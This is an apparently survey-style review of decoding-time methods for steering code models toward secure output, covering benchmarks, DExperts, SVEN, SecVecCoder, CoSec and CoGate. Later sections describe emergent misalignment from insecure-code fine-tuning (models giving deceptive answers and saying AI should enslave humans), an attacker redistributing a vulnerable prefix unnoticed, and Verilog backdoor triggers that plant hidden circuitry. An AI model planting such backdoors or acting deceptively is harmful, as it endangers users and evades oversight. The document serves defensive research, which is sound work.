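The highest recent rates come from CIPHER, which Manolov and colleagues built from 150 cryptographic tasks in Python. Between 56.0% and 89.1% of each model's programs had at least one vulnerability. A third of the prompts encouraged insecure practice, so this range doesn't represent ordinary requests about cryptography, let alone generated code in general. With neutral prompts, the range was 53.7% to 90.2%. GPT-4o judged the programs, and a manual check of 210 found it 85.65% accurate. There were no unit tests, so simple or incomplete programs may have had an advantage. The lowest rate came from a small model, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, and the highest from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

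Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 short functions in five languages that covers 31 CWEs, and ran each program against unit tests and attacks. Among the newest flagship models of seven families, the share of single attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's figure had been 30% with GPT-4o, though some of the improvement since then could come from models having seen the tasks in training. Almost every model still failed to remove line breaks from user input before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge entries.

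Results are much worse on larger tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real software, in seven languages and 24 CWEs. For each, they removed the affected function, the whole file or a larger part of the project, and asked coding agents to rebuild it from a description that never mentioned security. Six agents passed the hidden functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but passed the security tests as well on only 16.4% to 25.1%.

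GPT-5.6 Sol produced working but vulnerable code on 64% of these tasks, compared with 13% on CWEval. Task selection probably explains much of the difference, since every task comes from a place where the original code was vulnerable, and Wu and colleagues favoured complicated cases. Their figures therefore don't measure how much of the agents' everyday code is insecure. In Kadam's tests on SusVibes, another benchmark based on real projects, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of tasks.

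The share of attempts that produced working, secure code varied widely by type of flaw. Across the six agents, it was 34.3% for memory-safety tasks, 23.9% for injection and 0.7% for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. Wu and colleagues explain that a bounds check is local to the code being written, whereas the description never states the policy on which data to withhold. Steering individual tokens probably helps least with information exposure, because there is no standard safe phrase to favour.

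Asking a model for secure code can help, although the evidence is mixed. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting secure code, the share of results that were both working and secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three agents and by 1.1 for a fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 46.2% with little loss of functionality. In CIPHER, detailed security instructions lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 74.2% to 71.7%, possibly because the models were older and a single remaining cryptographic flaw was enough to count code as vulnerable. Tests of decoding-time steering need a baseline that adds a security request to the prompt, since this requires no extra models and no access to token probabilities.

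## Building an expert and an anti-expert for code security

To use DExperts against insecure code, a developer would fine-tune an expert on functions that programmers have repaired and an anti-expert on the vulnerable versions of those functions. At every token, the system would add the difference between their logits to the logits of an ordinary code model. There is no known published test of this design. *CoGate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists DExperts as related work but compares its own system with unsteered models, security fine-tuning and one earlier decoding method. Zhong and colleagues tested Air-Decoding only on English prose, so its use on code should count as untested too. The nearest evidence comes from methods that train similar pairs but combine them differently.

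### One choice in a database query

Suppose a code model has written `cursor.execute(` and has to begin the query. A formatted string, which starts with `f"`, can insert a variable directly into the command. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Weight | Result, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted string | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.188 | 0.103 | 0.045 |
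| Plain string | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 5.333 | 2.133 | 0.933 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

The weights add up to 2.286, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. Steering cuts the probability of a formatted string from 55% to 4.5%. However, a plain string is not yet a safe query:

```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '%s'" % email)
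cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

All three lines begin with a plain string, but only the last one keeps the address out of the command. The system therefore has to steer again after `email = `. If the base model is equally likely to continue a plain string safely or unsafely, steering the first choice alone raises the share of safe queries from 20% to 47%. If the expert gives the placeholder `?` a probability of 0.9 at the second choice and the anti-expert gives it 0.2, steering both choices raises the share to 91%.

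These figures make the design look better than it is. Many vulnerable programs join plain strings with `+`, so a real anti-expert would probably give the plain string more than 0.15. Formatted strings are also sometimes legitimate. SQL placeholders can stand for values but not for table names, so a program that picks a table from a fixed list may need a formatted string.

### When the flaw is a missing check

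The anti-expert can help suppress the code that creates an injection flaw. A missing bounds check leaves no single bad token to suppress, so the anti-expert can help only by giving `if` a low probability where the check belongs. This raises the ratio of the expert's probability for `if` to the anti-expert's.

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023), which introduced SVEN, gives an example of how a single token can decide whether code is secure. The prompt asked for code that returns an array element if the index is in bounds. CodeGen often wrote `if (i < 3)`, which lets a negative index through, whereas SVEN's secure prefix almost always produced a check of both bounds, such as `if(i < 3 && i >= 0)`. The two versions diverge after the 3, where the model writes either a closing bracket or `&&`. A fixed list of bad tokens would not include the closing bracket, because it is harmless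 almost everywhere else.

Some vulnerabilities come from omitting code that could have gone in several places. In C, a program that requests memory with `malloc` must check for failure before it uses the result, but the check can come one line after the call or several. An expert would have to track whether the code already contains the check and keep raising the probability of one until it does.

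### Training on nearly identical pairs

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev built SVEN's training set from security fixes on GitHub. It contains 803 pairs of Python and C/C++ functions, before and after the fix, covering nine CWEs. The functions average 95 lines overall and 188 lines for out-of-bounds reads. If a fix changes 20 tokens in a 1,000-token function, 98% of the loss terms in ordinary fine-tuning come from code that is the same in both versions.

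This similarity helps DExperts because the shared languages, libraries and style should cancel in the subtraction. But the security signal is only a small part of what each model learns. On the shared code, any remaining difference between the models is mostly noise from two separate training runs, and a high α would amplify it.

The subtraction also preserves every difference in the pair that is unrelated to security. One earlier dataset listed a commit as a path-traversal fix because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix", although the commit only changed a directory name. He and Vechev removed such cases by hand. When they trained on 15,207 uncurated pairs instead, security and functional correctness were worse than with the 803 curated ones.

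There is some evidence for using an expert alone. *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation* (2024) found that fine-tuning on secure code raised the share of secure programs in C and C++, with little loss of correctness. That result comes from ordinary generation with the fine-tuned model, so it does not show what an anti-expert would add.

### SVEN's secure and vulnerable prefixes

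SVEN deals with the shared code by training differently on changed and unchanged tokens. It learns two prefixes for a frozen code model, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, each about 0.1% of the model's size. A mask $m_t$ is 1 where token $x_t$ belongs to the changed code and 0 elsewhere. Let $c$ be the label of the training program, secure or vulnerable, and $\neg c$ the opposite label. The training minimises three losses:

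$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \ln \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1-m_t)\, \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}, c)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first loss trains each prefix to predict the changed code in its own class. The second trains the matching prefix to give those tokens a higher probability than the opposite prefix does. The third applies only to unchanged code, where it uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to penalise any departure from the original model's distribution. The total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$, with $w_{\text{CT}} = 4$ and $w_{\text{KL}} = 1.6$ for the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen. Higher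 values of $w_{\text{CT}}$ damaged functional correctness, and higher values of $w_{\text{KL}}$ weakened the control over security.

In one training pair, the vulnerable function inserts user content directly into a web page, and the repair wraps that content in `markupsafe.escape(...)`. Because the repair only adds characters, a mask based on changed characters would be 0 for the entire vulnerable version, and the pair would not train the vulnerable prefix. He and Vechev solved this by using character-level masks for secure programs and line-level masks for vulnerable ones. This mixture worked better than using either kind of mask for both. Treating the whole program as changed gave the worst results of the four options.

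The vulnerable prefix lowered CodeGen's score on the older security rate from 59.1% to 36.8%, but it barely changed the results for integer overflow, out-of-bounds writes and use of memory after its release. If an anti-expert behaves like the base model, then $z^- = z$, and DExperts at α = 1 reduces to

$$z + (z^+ - z) = z^+$$

For those three types of flaw, subtracting the vulnerable prefix would probably add little to using the secure prefix alone, unless α were higher.

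He and Vechev also tried replacing the prefixes with the comments "The following code is secure" and "The following code is vulnerable", but these gave no control over the security of CodeGen's output. A version of DExperts that builds both the expert and the anti-expert from prompts, as Trache did for toxicity, may therefore work poorly for code security, although current models follow instructions much better than CodeGen did.

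### Running the two prefixes through Air-Decoding

SVEN uses only one of its two prefixes during generation. Air-Decoding would run the frozen model three times per token: without a prefix, with the secure prefix and with the vulnerable one. SVEN's prefixes suit Air-Decoding well because the fraction inside $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$ is the class probability that Air-Decoding assigns to a single token before reconstruction. Training SVEN therefore raises the probability of the required class on changed code. On unchanged code, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ keeps that probability near 0.5 by keeping both prefixes close to the base model, and therefore to each other.

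Reconstruction, the step that replaces each probability $P$ with $-1/\ln P$, could help or harm code. In this invented example, `await` and `markupsafe` are alternatives at one step, and the bracket comes from a different step, where almost no other token is possible.

| Token | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix | Class probability before | Class probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `await` | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
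| `markupsafe` | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.990 | 0.685 |
| `)` | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.498 | 0.091 |

At ω = 10, the attribute weights multiply the odds of `markupsafe` over `await` by 927 without reconstruction and by 23 with it. Suppose the base model makes `await` 300 times as likely as `markupsafe`. Without reconstruction, the combined system makes `markupsafe` about 3 times as likely as `await`. With reconstruction, `await` is about 13 times as likely as `markupsafe`. This protects the program's syntax if `await` is the right keyword, but if the content is about to go into a web page, it suppresses the one rare token that would have made the program secure.

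Reconstruction can also penalise a nearly forced token, as it does here by cutting the bracket's class probability from 0.498 to 0.091. A code version of Air-Decoding should probably truncate the base model's distribution first, as DExperts does. With a nucleus of 0.95, a bracket with a base probability of 0.999 would be the only candidate, so steering could not remove it.

The way Air-Decoding accounts for earlier tokens also suits security poorly. As the text accumulates evidence of the wanted attribute, the number δ shrinks and steering weakens. One injection flaw makes a program insecure however careful the rest of it is, so weaker steering is less appropriate here than for a review, which can be positive overall despite one complaint. Suppose the system has just chosen the plain string in the database example, with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15 under the two prefixes. After reconstruction,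 this choice lowers δ from 1 to 0.12. If the choice between `markupsafe` and `await` came next, the preference for `markupsafe` would fall from 23:1 to less than 2:1. Resetting δ to 1 at every statement might prevent this, with the drawback of stronger steering in long programs.

### SecVecCoder: adding and subtracting weights

The closest tested relative of the DExperts design acts on a model's weights. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tuned one copy of a code model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two "task vectors", $\tau_{\text{sec}}$ and $\tau_{\text{insec}}$. Their method, SecVecCoder, produces a single model from them:

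$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - \theta\,\tau_{\text{insec}}, \qquad \theta = 1.5$$

They also tested an operator called Contrast, $W_{\text{base}} + \theta(\tau_{\text{sec}} - \tau_{\text{insec}})$, which is close to DExperts. For small changes to the weights, logits change roughly linearly, so $z^+ \approx z + J\tau_{\text{sec}}$ and $z^- \approx z + J\tau_{\text{insec}}$, where the matrix $J$ gives the effect of each weight on each logit. The Contrast model's logits are then approximately

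$$z + \theta J(\tau_{\text{sec}} - \tau_{\text{insec}}) \approx z + \theta\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

This is the DExperts formula with θ as the control strength. The approximation gets worse as the changes grow, so success in weight space makes the logit version more plausible but does not show that it works.

The training method strongly affected the directions of the task vectors. After ordinary fine-tuning on SVEN's pairs, the secure and insecure vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.33 and 0.77 across six models (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). Wang and colleagues then used localized preference optimization, which trains each copy to prefer either the secure or the insecure version of a function, based on the tokens where the two versions differ. The similarities fell to between −0.73 and 0.03.

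Relative to the secure copy alone, the Contrast operator improved secure-pass@1 by an average of only 3.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, but 19.0% with localized training. Both figures are optimistic because they use the best value of θ for each model. The difference suggests that fine-tuning an expert and an anti-expert in the ordinary way, as in the original DExperts, would waste much of the value of paired code.

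The table gives secure-pass@1 in percent on 17 CodeGuard+ prompts, which cover the nine CWEs in SVEN's training data. Each model answered every prompt 100 times.

| Model | Unsteered | SVEN | SCoDE | Secure vector added | Insecure vector subtracted | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
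| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6 | 49.4 | 64.2 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2 | 69.4 | 59.8 | 65.2 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 58.2 | 62.4 | 57.2 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |

On average, adding the secure vector raised the score from 61.6% to 67.8%, subtracting the insecure vector alone raised it to 70.9%, and doing both raised it to 78.9%. Subtracting the insecure vector therefore helped even when the secure vector was also added, which is the most encouraging result for an anti-expert in code. SecVecCoder beat every earlier method in the comparison on five of the six models. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, where SVEN did better and SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method, scored 79.3%.

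The size of these gains is less certain. Wang and colleagues chose θ = 1.5 after seeing results on the same 17 prompts, which favours their method. With so few prompts, each one counts for almost six percentage points. CodeQL was the only security check, so the scores leave out any vulnerabilities it missed.

SCoDE steers during generation, and in that respect it is closer to DExperts than SecVecCoder is. It trains a steering matrix at the model's output layer and applies it through contrastive decoding. In these tests, SCoDE made working programs more likely to be secure on all six models. But fewer programs worked, as pass@1 fell by 2.9 to 18.4 points, and secure-pass@1 improved on only three models. The developers of a competing method produced these figures, although they used the settings that SCoDE's developers recommend.

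Steering only some tokens might limit such damage. *USCD* (2024) uses contrastive decoding to improve code quality rather than security. It subtracts the scores that the same model gives after a deliberately poor prompt, but only where the model's prediction is uncertain. A DExperts system for code could likewise leave alone the syntax that the base model predicts confidently, but it might then miss flaws that the model also predicts confidently.

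SecVecCoder runs as fast as the original model because it does the arithmetic once, before generation. DExperts would have to run three models at every token, but it would let the user change α for each request and steer a large model with small experts. SecVecCoder instead needs access to the model's weights and fine-tuned copies of that same model.

### Flaw types absent from the training data

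A security pair is more useful if it also helps with flaws absent from its training data. With beam sampling, SVEN's secure-pass@1 is 51.09% on its training CWEs and 27.88% on the others. The gap suggests that SVEN generalises poorly, but the second group may simply be harder. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* does not give separate scores for unsteered CodeGen on the two groups, which would help distinguish these explanations.

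The overall scores suggest that the prompts on unfamiliar CWEs are harder even for unsteered CodeGen. Its secure-pass@1 with beam sampling was 33.77% across all 91 prompts, and SVEN raised it by 2.53 points. If the whole gain came from the 33 prompts on familiar CWEs, SVEN would have raised the score on those prompts by 7 points. Unsteered CodeGen would then score about 44% on familiar CWEs and 28% on unfamiliar ones, so the prompts themselves would account for 16 of the 23 points in SVEN's fall. For SVEN to account for the whole fall, its prefix would have to raise the score on familiar prompts by 17 points and lower it on the rest by 6.

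In He and Vechev's own tests, the secure prefix's benefit seemed to transfer partly to CWEs it wasn't trained on. The prefix raised the older security rate by 33.2 points on the nine training CWEs, 23.7 points on four other CWEs and 8.2 points on 13 more. Some of the programs behind these gains may not work.

SecVecCoder, trained on the same nine CWEs, improved secure-pass@1 by 2.0 to 39.1 points across all six models on 12 prompts from four other CWEs. This is better evidence of transfer because secure-pass@1 counts only working programs. However, some of the new flaws are similar to the old ones. One "unseen" task asks for code that returns the value at an array index chosen by the user, which is nearly the same as an out-of-bounds read task in the main set. Transfer to a different kind of problem, such as weak cryptography or missing access rules, would need separate tests.

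### The anti-expert as a hazard

An anti-expert for code security writes vulnerable programs, just as one for toxicity writes insults. Its effects may also spread beyond code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of these models gave malicious advice and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone does not explain the effect.

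The finding doesn't imply that subtracting such a model's scores would make the base model misaligned. The base model's weights stay unchanged, and the anti-expert never chooses a token by itself. If the anti-expert gives hostile text a higher probability, subtracting its scores makes that text less likely in the output. It is also unclear whether a small code-completion model trained on single functions would change as Betley and colleagues' chat models did.

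However, the subtraction would no longer affect only security, because any broad change in the anti-expert that the expert does not share remains in $z^+ - z^-$, and α amplifies it. Subtracting even an undesirable change can cause problems. If the anti-expert became unusually willing to comply with harmful requests, for example, the combined system could refuse ordinary ones. Training both models with the same instructions and pairing every vulnerable function with its repair should reduce such differences, and presenting the vulnerable examples openly as teaching material might also help. There is no direct evidence for any of these precautions in a DExperts system for code, so tests of such a system should include conversations unrelated to programming.

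The stored anti-expert is a risk even if the combined system behaves well. Running it alone, or giving α the wrong sign, would produce vulnerable code. He and Vechev warn that an attacker could add SVEN's vulnerable prefix to an open model and redistribute it. With that prefix, CodeGen 2.7B still solved 12.5% of ordinary programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 14.0% without it, so users might not notice anything wrong.

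## Letting a small secure model propose tokens: CoSec and CoGate

Co-decoding steers a code model with one small model trained on secure code and needs no anti-expert. The small model proposes each token, and the system uses the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep it. *CoSec* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for code security. Several teams have since tested it on code models, so the evidence for it is more direct than the evidence for a DExperts pair.

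### The acceptance rule

Let $S$ be the small secure model's probabilities for the next token and $B$ the base model's. Generation repeats four steps:

1. Both models read the text so far.
2. The system draws a candidate token $\tilde{x}$ from $S$.
3. It accepts the candidate if

$$a < \min\left(1, \frac{B(\tilde{x})}{S(\tilde{x})}\right)$$

where the threshold $a$ is 0.3 by default. Since $a$ is below 1, this just means that $B(\tilde{x})$ must exceed $0.3\,S(\tilde{x})$.

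4. If the candidate fails, the system draws a token from $B$ instead.

Speculative decoding accepts a small model's proposals at random, in such a way that the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. Co-decoding uses a fixed threshold, which pulls the output towards the small model. If $R$ is the total probability that $S$ gives to tokens that would fail the test, a token's final probability is

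$$P(v) = \begin{cases} S(v) + R\,B(v) & \text{if } B(v) > a\,S(v) \\ R\,B(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier database example, the base model gave a plain string a probability of 0.40 and the expert gave it 0.80. With that expert as the secure model, every token passes the test, so the output follows $S$ and uses a plain string 80% of the time, compared with 93% under DExperts. The next table uses the same expert and anti-expert but a base model that prefers the formatted string more strongly.

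| Next token | Base, B | Secure model, S | B/S | Accepted | Co-decoding | DExperts, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted string | 0.75 | 0.15 | 5 | yes | 0.75 | 0.112 |
| Plain string | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | no | 0.16 | 0.848 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | yes | 0.09 | 0.040 |

The secure model proposes the plain string 80% of the time, and the system rejects it every time. The base model then picks a plain string in only a fifth of those cases, so steering lowers the safer token's probability from 0.20 to 0.16. Steering lowers the probability of every token that fails the test, because $R$ is at most 1. If the base model had given the plain string 0.25 instead of 0.20, the system would have accepted it and its final probability would have been 0.80. Adding logits avoids this jump, because a small change in the base model's probabilities produces only a small change in the result.

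### CoSec's training and reported gains

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model in each family: CodeGen 350M, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and StarCoderBase 1B. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here about 0.11% of the model's parameters. They trained on 710 function pairs from He and Vechev's collection, covering the same nine CWEs as SVEN. The loss keeps SVEN's terms for changed and unchanged code but drops the comparison with vulnerable code, so the vulnerable versions serve only to show which code changed.

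One secure model can work with every larger model that uses the same tokenizer, whereas SVEN needs a new prefix for each model size. Li and colleagues also say CoSec suits models behind a commercial interface. The interface would have to return the base model's probability for whichever token the secure model proposes, and that token will often be missing from a list of the top five.

According to its abstract, CoSec improves "the average security ratio of six base models by 5.02%-37.14%". These are relative gains. On the nine CWEs in the training data, the six models' average gains ranged from 5.02% to 21.26%. The 37.14% is the result for one model, CodeGen 2.7B, on four CWEs absent from the training data, so it does not belong to that average.

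The 37.14% figure depends on the averaging method. It is the mean of the relative changes for the four CWEs, which were +17%, +58%, −31% and +104%. Averaging the security ratios first gives a smaller increase of 25%, from 50.7% to 63.1%. The largest gain was on hard-coded passwords and keys, where the ratio rose from 37.4% to 76.3%. The ratio for incorrect file permissions fell from 69.8% to 47.9%.

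The security ratio is the same metric as the older security rate. Li and colleagues measured correctness separately on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests. The table shows percentages. Both models ran at a temperature of 0.4, except in the last column, which averages over six combinations of temperatures.

| Base model | Security ratio, unsteered | Security ratio, CoSec | pass@1, unsteered | pass@1, CoSec | Average relative security gain |
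|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 55.4 | 67.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| CodeGen 2.7B | 56.0 | 66.1 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 16.2 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 68.2 | 72.9 | 17.7 | 13.4 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 68.9 | 79.6 | 27.9 | 27.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 71.7 | 74.9 | 43.7 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 63.7 | 73.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 |

Within each family, the gain shrank as the base model grew, while the secure model stayed the same size. Li and colleagues say functional correctness was maintained, with average changes between −8.5% and +97.9%. That range presumably includes pass@50 and pass@100, which often rose. CodeGen 6.1B's pass@1 fell by about a quarter, and it fell further, to 9.8%, when the secure model sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Li and colleagues measured security and correctness separately, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so their results cannot show how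 often a program was both secure and correct.

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 improved correctness but lowered security. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the security ratio fell from 76.8% to 62.1%, below the unsteered model's 71.7%. This may be because a higher threshold rejects more of the secure model's preferred tokens, and under the formula above, each rejected token becomes less likely than it would be under the base model alone.

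### A less favourable retest

*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* retested CoSec, mostly on newer models, as a baseline for model editing, which changes a small subset of a model's weights. The researchers followed CoSec's official implementation, and David Lo worked on both papers, which reduces the risk that the comparison unfairly favours model editing. On familiar CWEs, CoSec raised the security ratio by a relative average of only 1.46%. The ratio rose from 67.7% to 74.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose secure model was the same size, but fell from 74.1% to 64.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, whose secure model had 0.5 billion parameters.

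Small changes to a prompt also weakened the method. The researchers took one SQL-injection prompt and varied its comments, imports and database library without changing the task. CoSec lowered the average security ratio across six models from 88.6% without steering to 81.2%. However, it improved the average ratio for five of the six models on 17 CWEs outside the training data.

The most useful test was on CodeGuard+, which scores security and correctness together. CoSec lowered secure-pass@1 for seven of eight models, and the average fell from 44.3% without steering to 36.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 45.9% to 27.3%. CoSec's higher security ratio therefore did not yield more programs that were both secure and correct.

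The two papers also report different slowdowns. Li and colleagues found that the time to generate 20 tokens rose 18% for CodeGen 6.1B, from 1.06 to 1.25 seconds, and 27% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, from 0.64 to 0.81 seconds. In the retest, generation took two to three times as long. Larger secure models could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### CoSec+ and distillation

A small model is usually a worse programmer than the model it guides, so accepting its tokens can lower the quality of the program. CoSec+, a 2025 successor from largely the same team, therefore trains the small model to imitate the base model's predictions, a step called distillation, before training it for security. The acceptance rule stays the same.

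Distillation should make the small model's proposals more likely to work. It should also bring $S$ closer to $B$ on ordinary code, so fewer proposals fail the test. The developers report security improvements of 0.8% to 37.7% and better functional correctness for most of the models they tested. However, a secure model distilled from one base model may suit that model best, which would weaken the case for sharing it across a model family.

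### When an unsure model gets its way

Hu and colleagues designed CoGate in July 2026 to fix a flaw in this acceptance rule. For a given $B$, the ratio $B/S$ grows as $S$ shrinks, so the less probability the secure model gives its own proposal, the more easily that proposal passes. At the default threshold of 0.3:

| Proposal | S | B | B/S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | reject |
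| Unsure | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | accept |

A single acceptance of the second kind may be harmless, since the base model gives that token a higher probability than the secure model does, but repeated acceptances cause damage. Suppose the secure model spreads its probability evenly over $V$ tokens. Each proposal is then a random token with $S = 1/V$, and the system accepts it whenever $B > a/V$. With 50,000 tokens, this threshold is about six in a million. If 500 tokens exceed it, 1% of steps produce a random one of them, or about two or three in a 256-token program. If 20,000 tokens exceed it because the base model is also uncertain, 40% of steps do. Hu and colleagues argue that both models are most likely to be uncertain in unfamiliar code, where security guidance matters most.

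CoGate adds a check before step 2. It calculates how confident the secure model is and lets it propose a token only if that confidence exceeds a second threshold, τ. Otherwise the base model chooses alone. Hu and colleagues tested two measures of confidence, the highest probability in $S$ and the normalised entropy:

$$c_{\max} = \max_v S(v), \qquad c_{\text{ent}} = 1 - \frac{H(S)}{\ln V}$$

where $H(S) = -\sum_v S(v) \ln S(v)$ is large when the probability is spread over many tokens. The measures need separate thresholds. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that divides its probability evenly among 75 tokens still has $c_{\text{ent}} = 0.60$, but its $c_{\max}$ is only 0.013.

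The gate fixes only half of the problem in the table. It opens at $S = 0.8$, but the old ratio test still applies, and 0.25 still fails it. CoGate can therefore block the secure model's tokens when its confidence is low, but it cannot help them override the base model when its confidence is high. In the formatted-string example, CoGate would still leave the plain string at 16%.

### CoGate's experiments

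Hu and colleagues steered six models from four families and trained the smallest model in each family with the CoSec+ recipe. StarCoder 1B was the smallest in its family and also one of the six steered models, so they skipped its distillation. They compared CoGate with CoSec+, the unsteered models, and each base model trained for security with LoRA. The main benchmark was CWEval, and the table gives the percentage of single attempts that passed both its functional and security tests.

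| Base model | Unsteered | LoRA | CoSec+ | CoGate, highest probability | CoGate, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 7.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| CodeGen 6.1B | 10.5 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 14.4 | 12.6 |
| StarCoder 1B | 8.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| StarCoder 7B | 10.9 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.2 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 13.6 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 19.8 |

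Both versions of CoGate average 13.3%, compared with 11.9% for CoSec+ and 10.0% without steering. The lead over CoSec+ is about 1.5 points, or fewer than two of CWEval's 119 tasks. The paper's headline gain of 12.6 points, from 44.2% to 56.8%, comes from Qwen2.5-Coder 14B with ten attempts per task. As with secure-pass@5, this gain helps only someone who can tell which of the programs is secure.

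On the other tests, CoGate beat CoSec+ in most cases. With the entropy gate, StarCoder 1B scored 37.7% on the older security rate for familiar CWEs, below both CoSec+ (56.4%) and the unsteered model (40.9%). For StarCoder 7B, the entropy gate raised that rate from 70.8% to 82.6% but lowered pass@1 on HumanEval from 19.5% to 15.2%.

Three details make these results less certain. Hu and colleagues chose τ for each family by maximising the ten-attempt CWEval score on a development split, while CoSec+ kept its default threshold. They describe CWEval's flaw types as unseen in training, but elsewhere say only that the training data contain few examples of its languages and scenarios. The absolute scores also differ from those in earlier work, with unsteered DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B reaching a HumanEval pass@1 of 20.2% here and 43.7% in the CoSec paper. The small difference in temperature seems insufficient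 to explain this gap.

The explanation behind the gate has better support. Hu and colleagues stopped StarCoder 7B at fixed points in its programs and continued from each point in three ways: with a token the secure model proposed with high confidence, with one it proposed with low confidence, and with the base model's own token. They sampled 25 continuations per branch and compared how many were both secure and correct. Interventions were harmful on average at a threshold of 0.1, helped most between about 0.5 and 0.7, and had no effect above 0.9, where the secure model almost never intervened.

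Higher temperatures flatten the secure model's distribution, which should make the old rule accept more noise. As this explanation predicts, the entropy gate's average lead over CoSec+ in the ten-attempt test grew from 1.7 points at a temperature of 0.4 to 8.4 points at 1.0. Users who sample code at low temperature therefore gain less from the gate.

Hu and colleagues say the gate itself adds negligible overhead because it uses probabilities the secure model has already computed, but they give no timings. Both models still have to run, so CoGate should be about as slow as CoSec+.

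### Comparing two readings of one prompt

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement to decide how much to trust a prompt. It protects models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, against backdoors rather than ordinary coding mistakes. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that a trigger phrase makes the model add malicious circuitry. In the paper's tests, this circuitry was a two-line hidden register that copies the circuit's input. It passes every functional test, and nobody can patch it once the chip is made.

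The defence assumes that attackers hide triggers in wording that does not affect what the circuit does, such as "Make sure the code is correct". A 0.6-billion-parameter model reduces the request to its functional requirements, for example "8-bit synchronous counter". The code model then reads both versions, which gives logits $z_{\text{full}}$ and $z_{\text{key}}$, and the system combines them:

$$z = z_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{key}})$$

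$D$ is the root mean square difference between the two sets of logits, and β is 1.5. The full request keeps 86% of its influence when $D = 0.1$ and 5% when $D = 2$. SecDecoding, the defence against jailbreaks, also steers more strongly when its two sources differ, but it needs two trained versions of a small model instead of two prompts.

Yang and colleagues poisoned three 7-billion-parameter models with three kinds of trigger. On the 156 tasks of VerilogEval, the defence reduced the attacks' average success rate from about 89% to 2.16%, while having GPT-5 paraphrase the request left it at 23.93%. On 56 tasks from a second benchmark, the defence reduced the success rate to 1.39%. With the defence, the share of VerilogEval tasks that the poisoned models solved rose from 35.9% to 44.2% for CodeLlama, hardly changed for DeepSeek-Coder, and fell from 45.9% to 44.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

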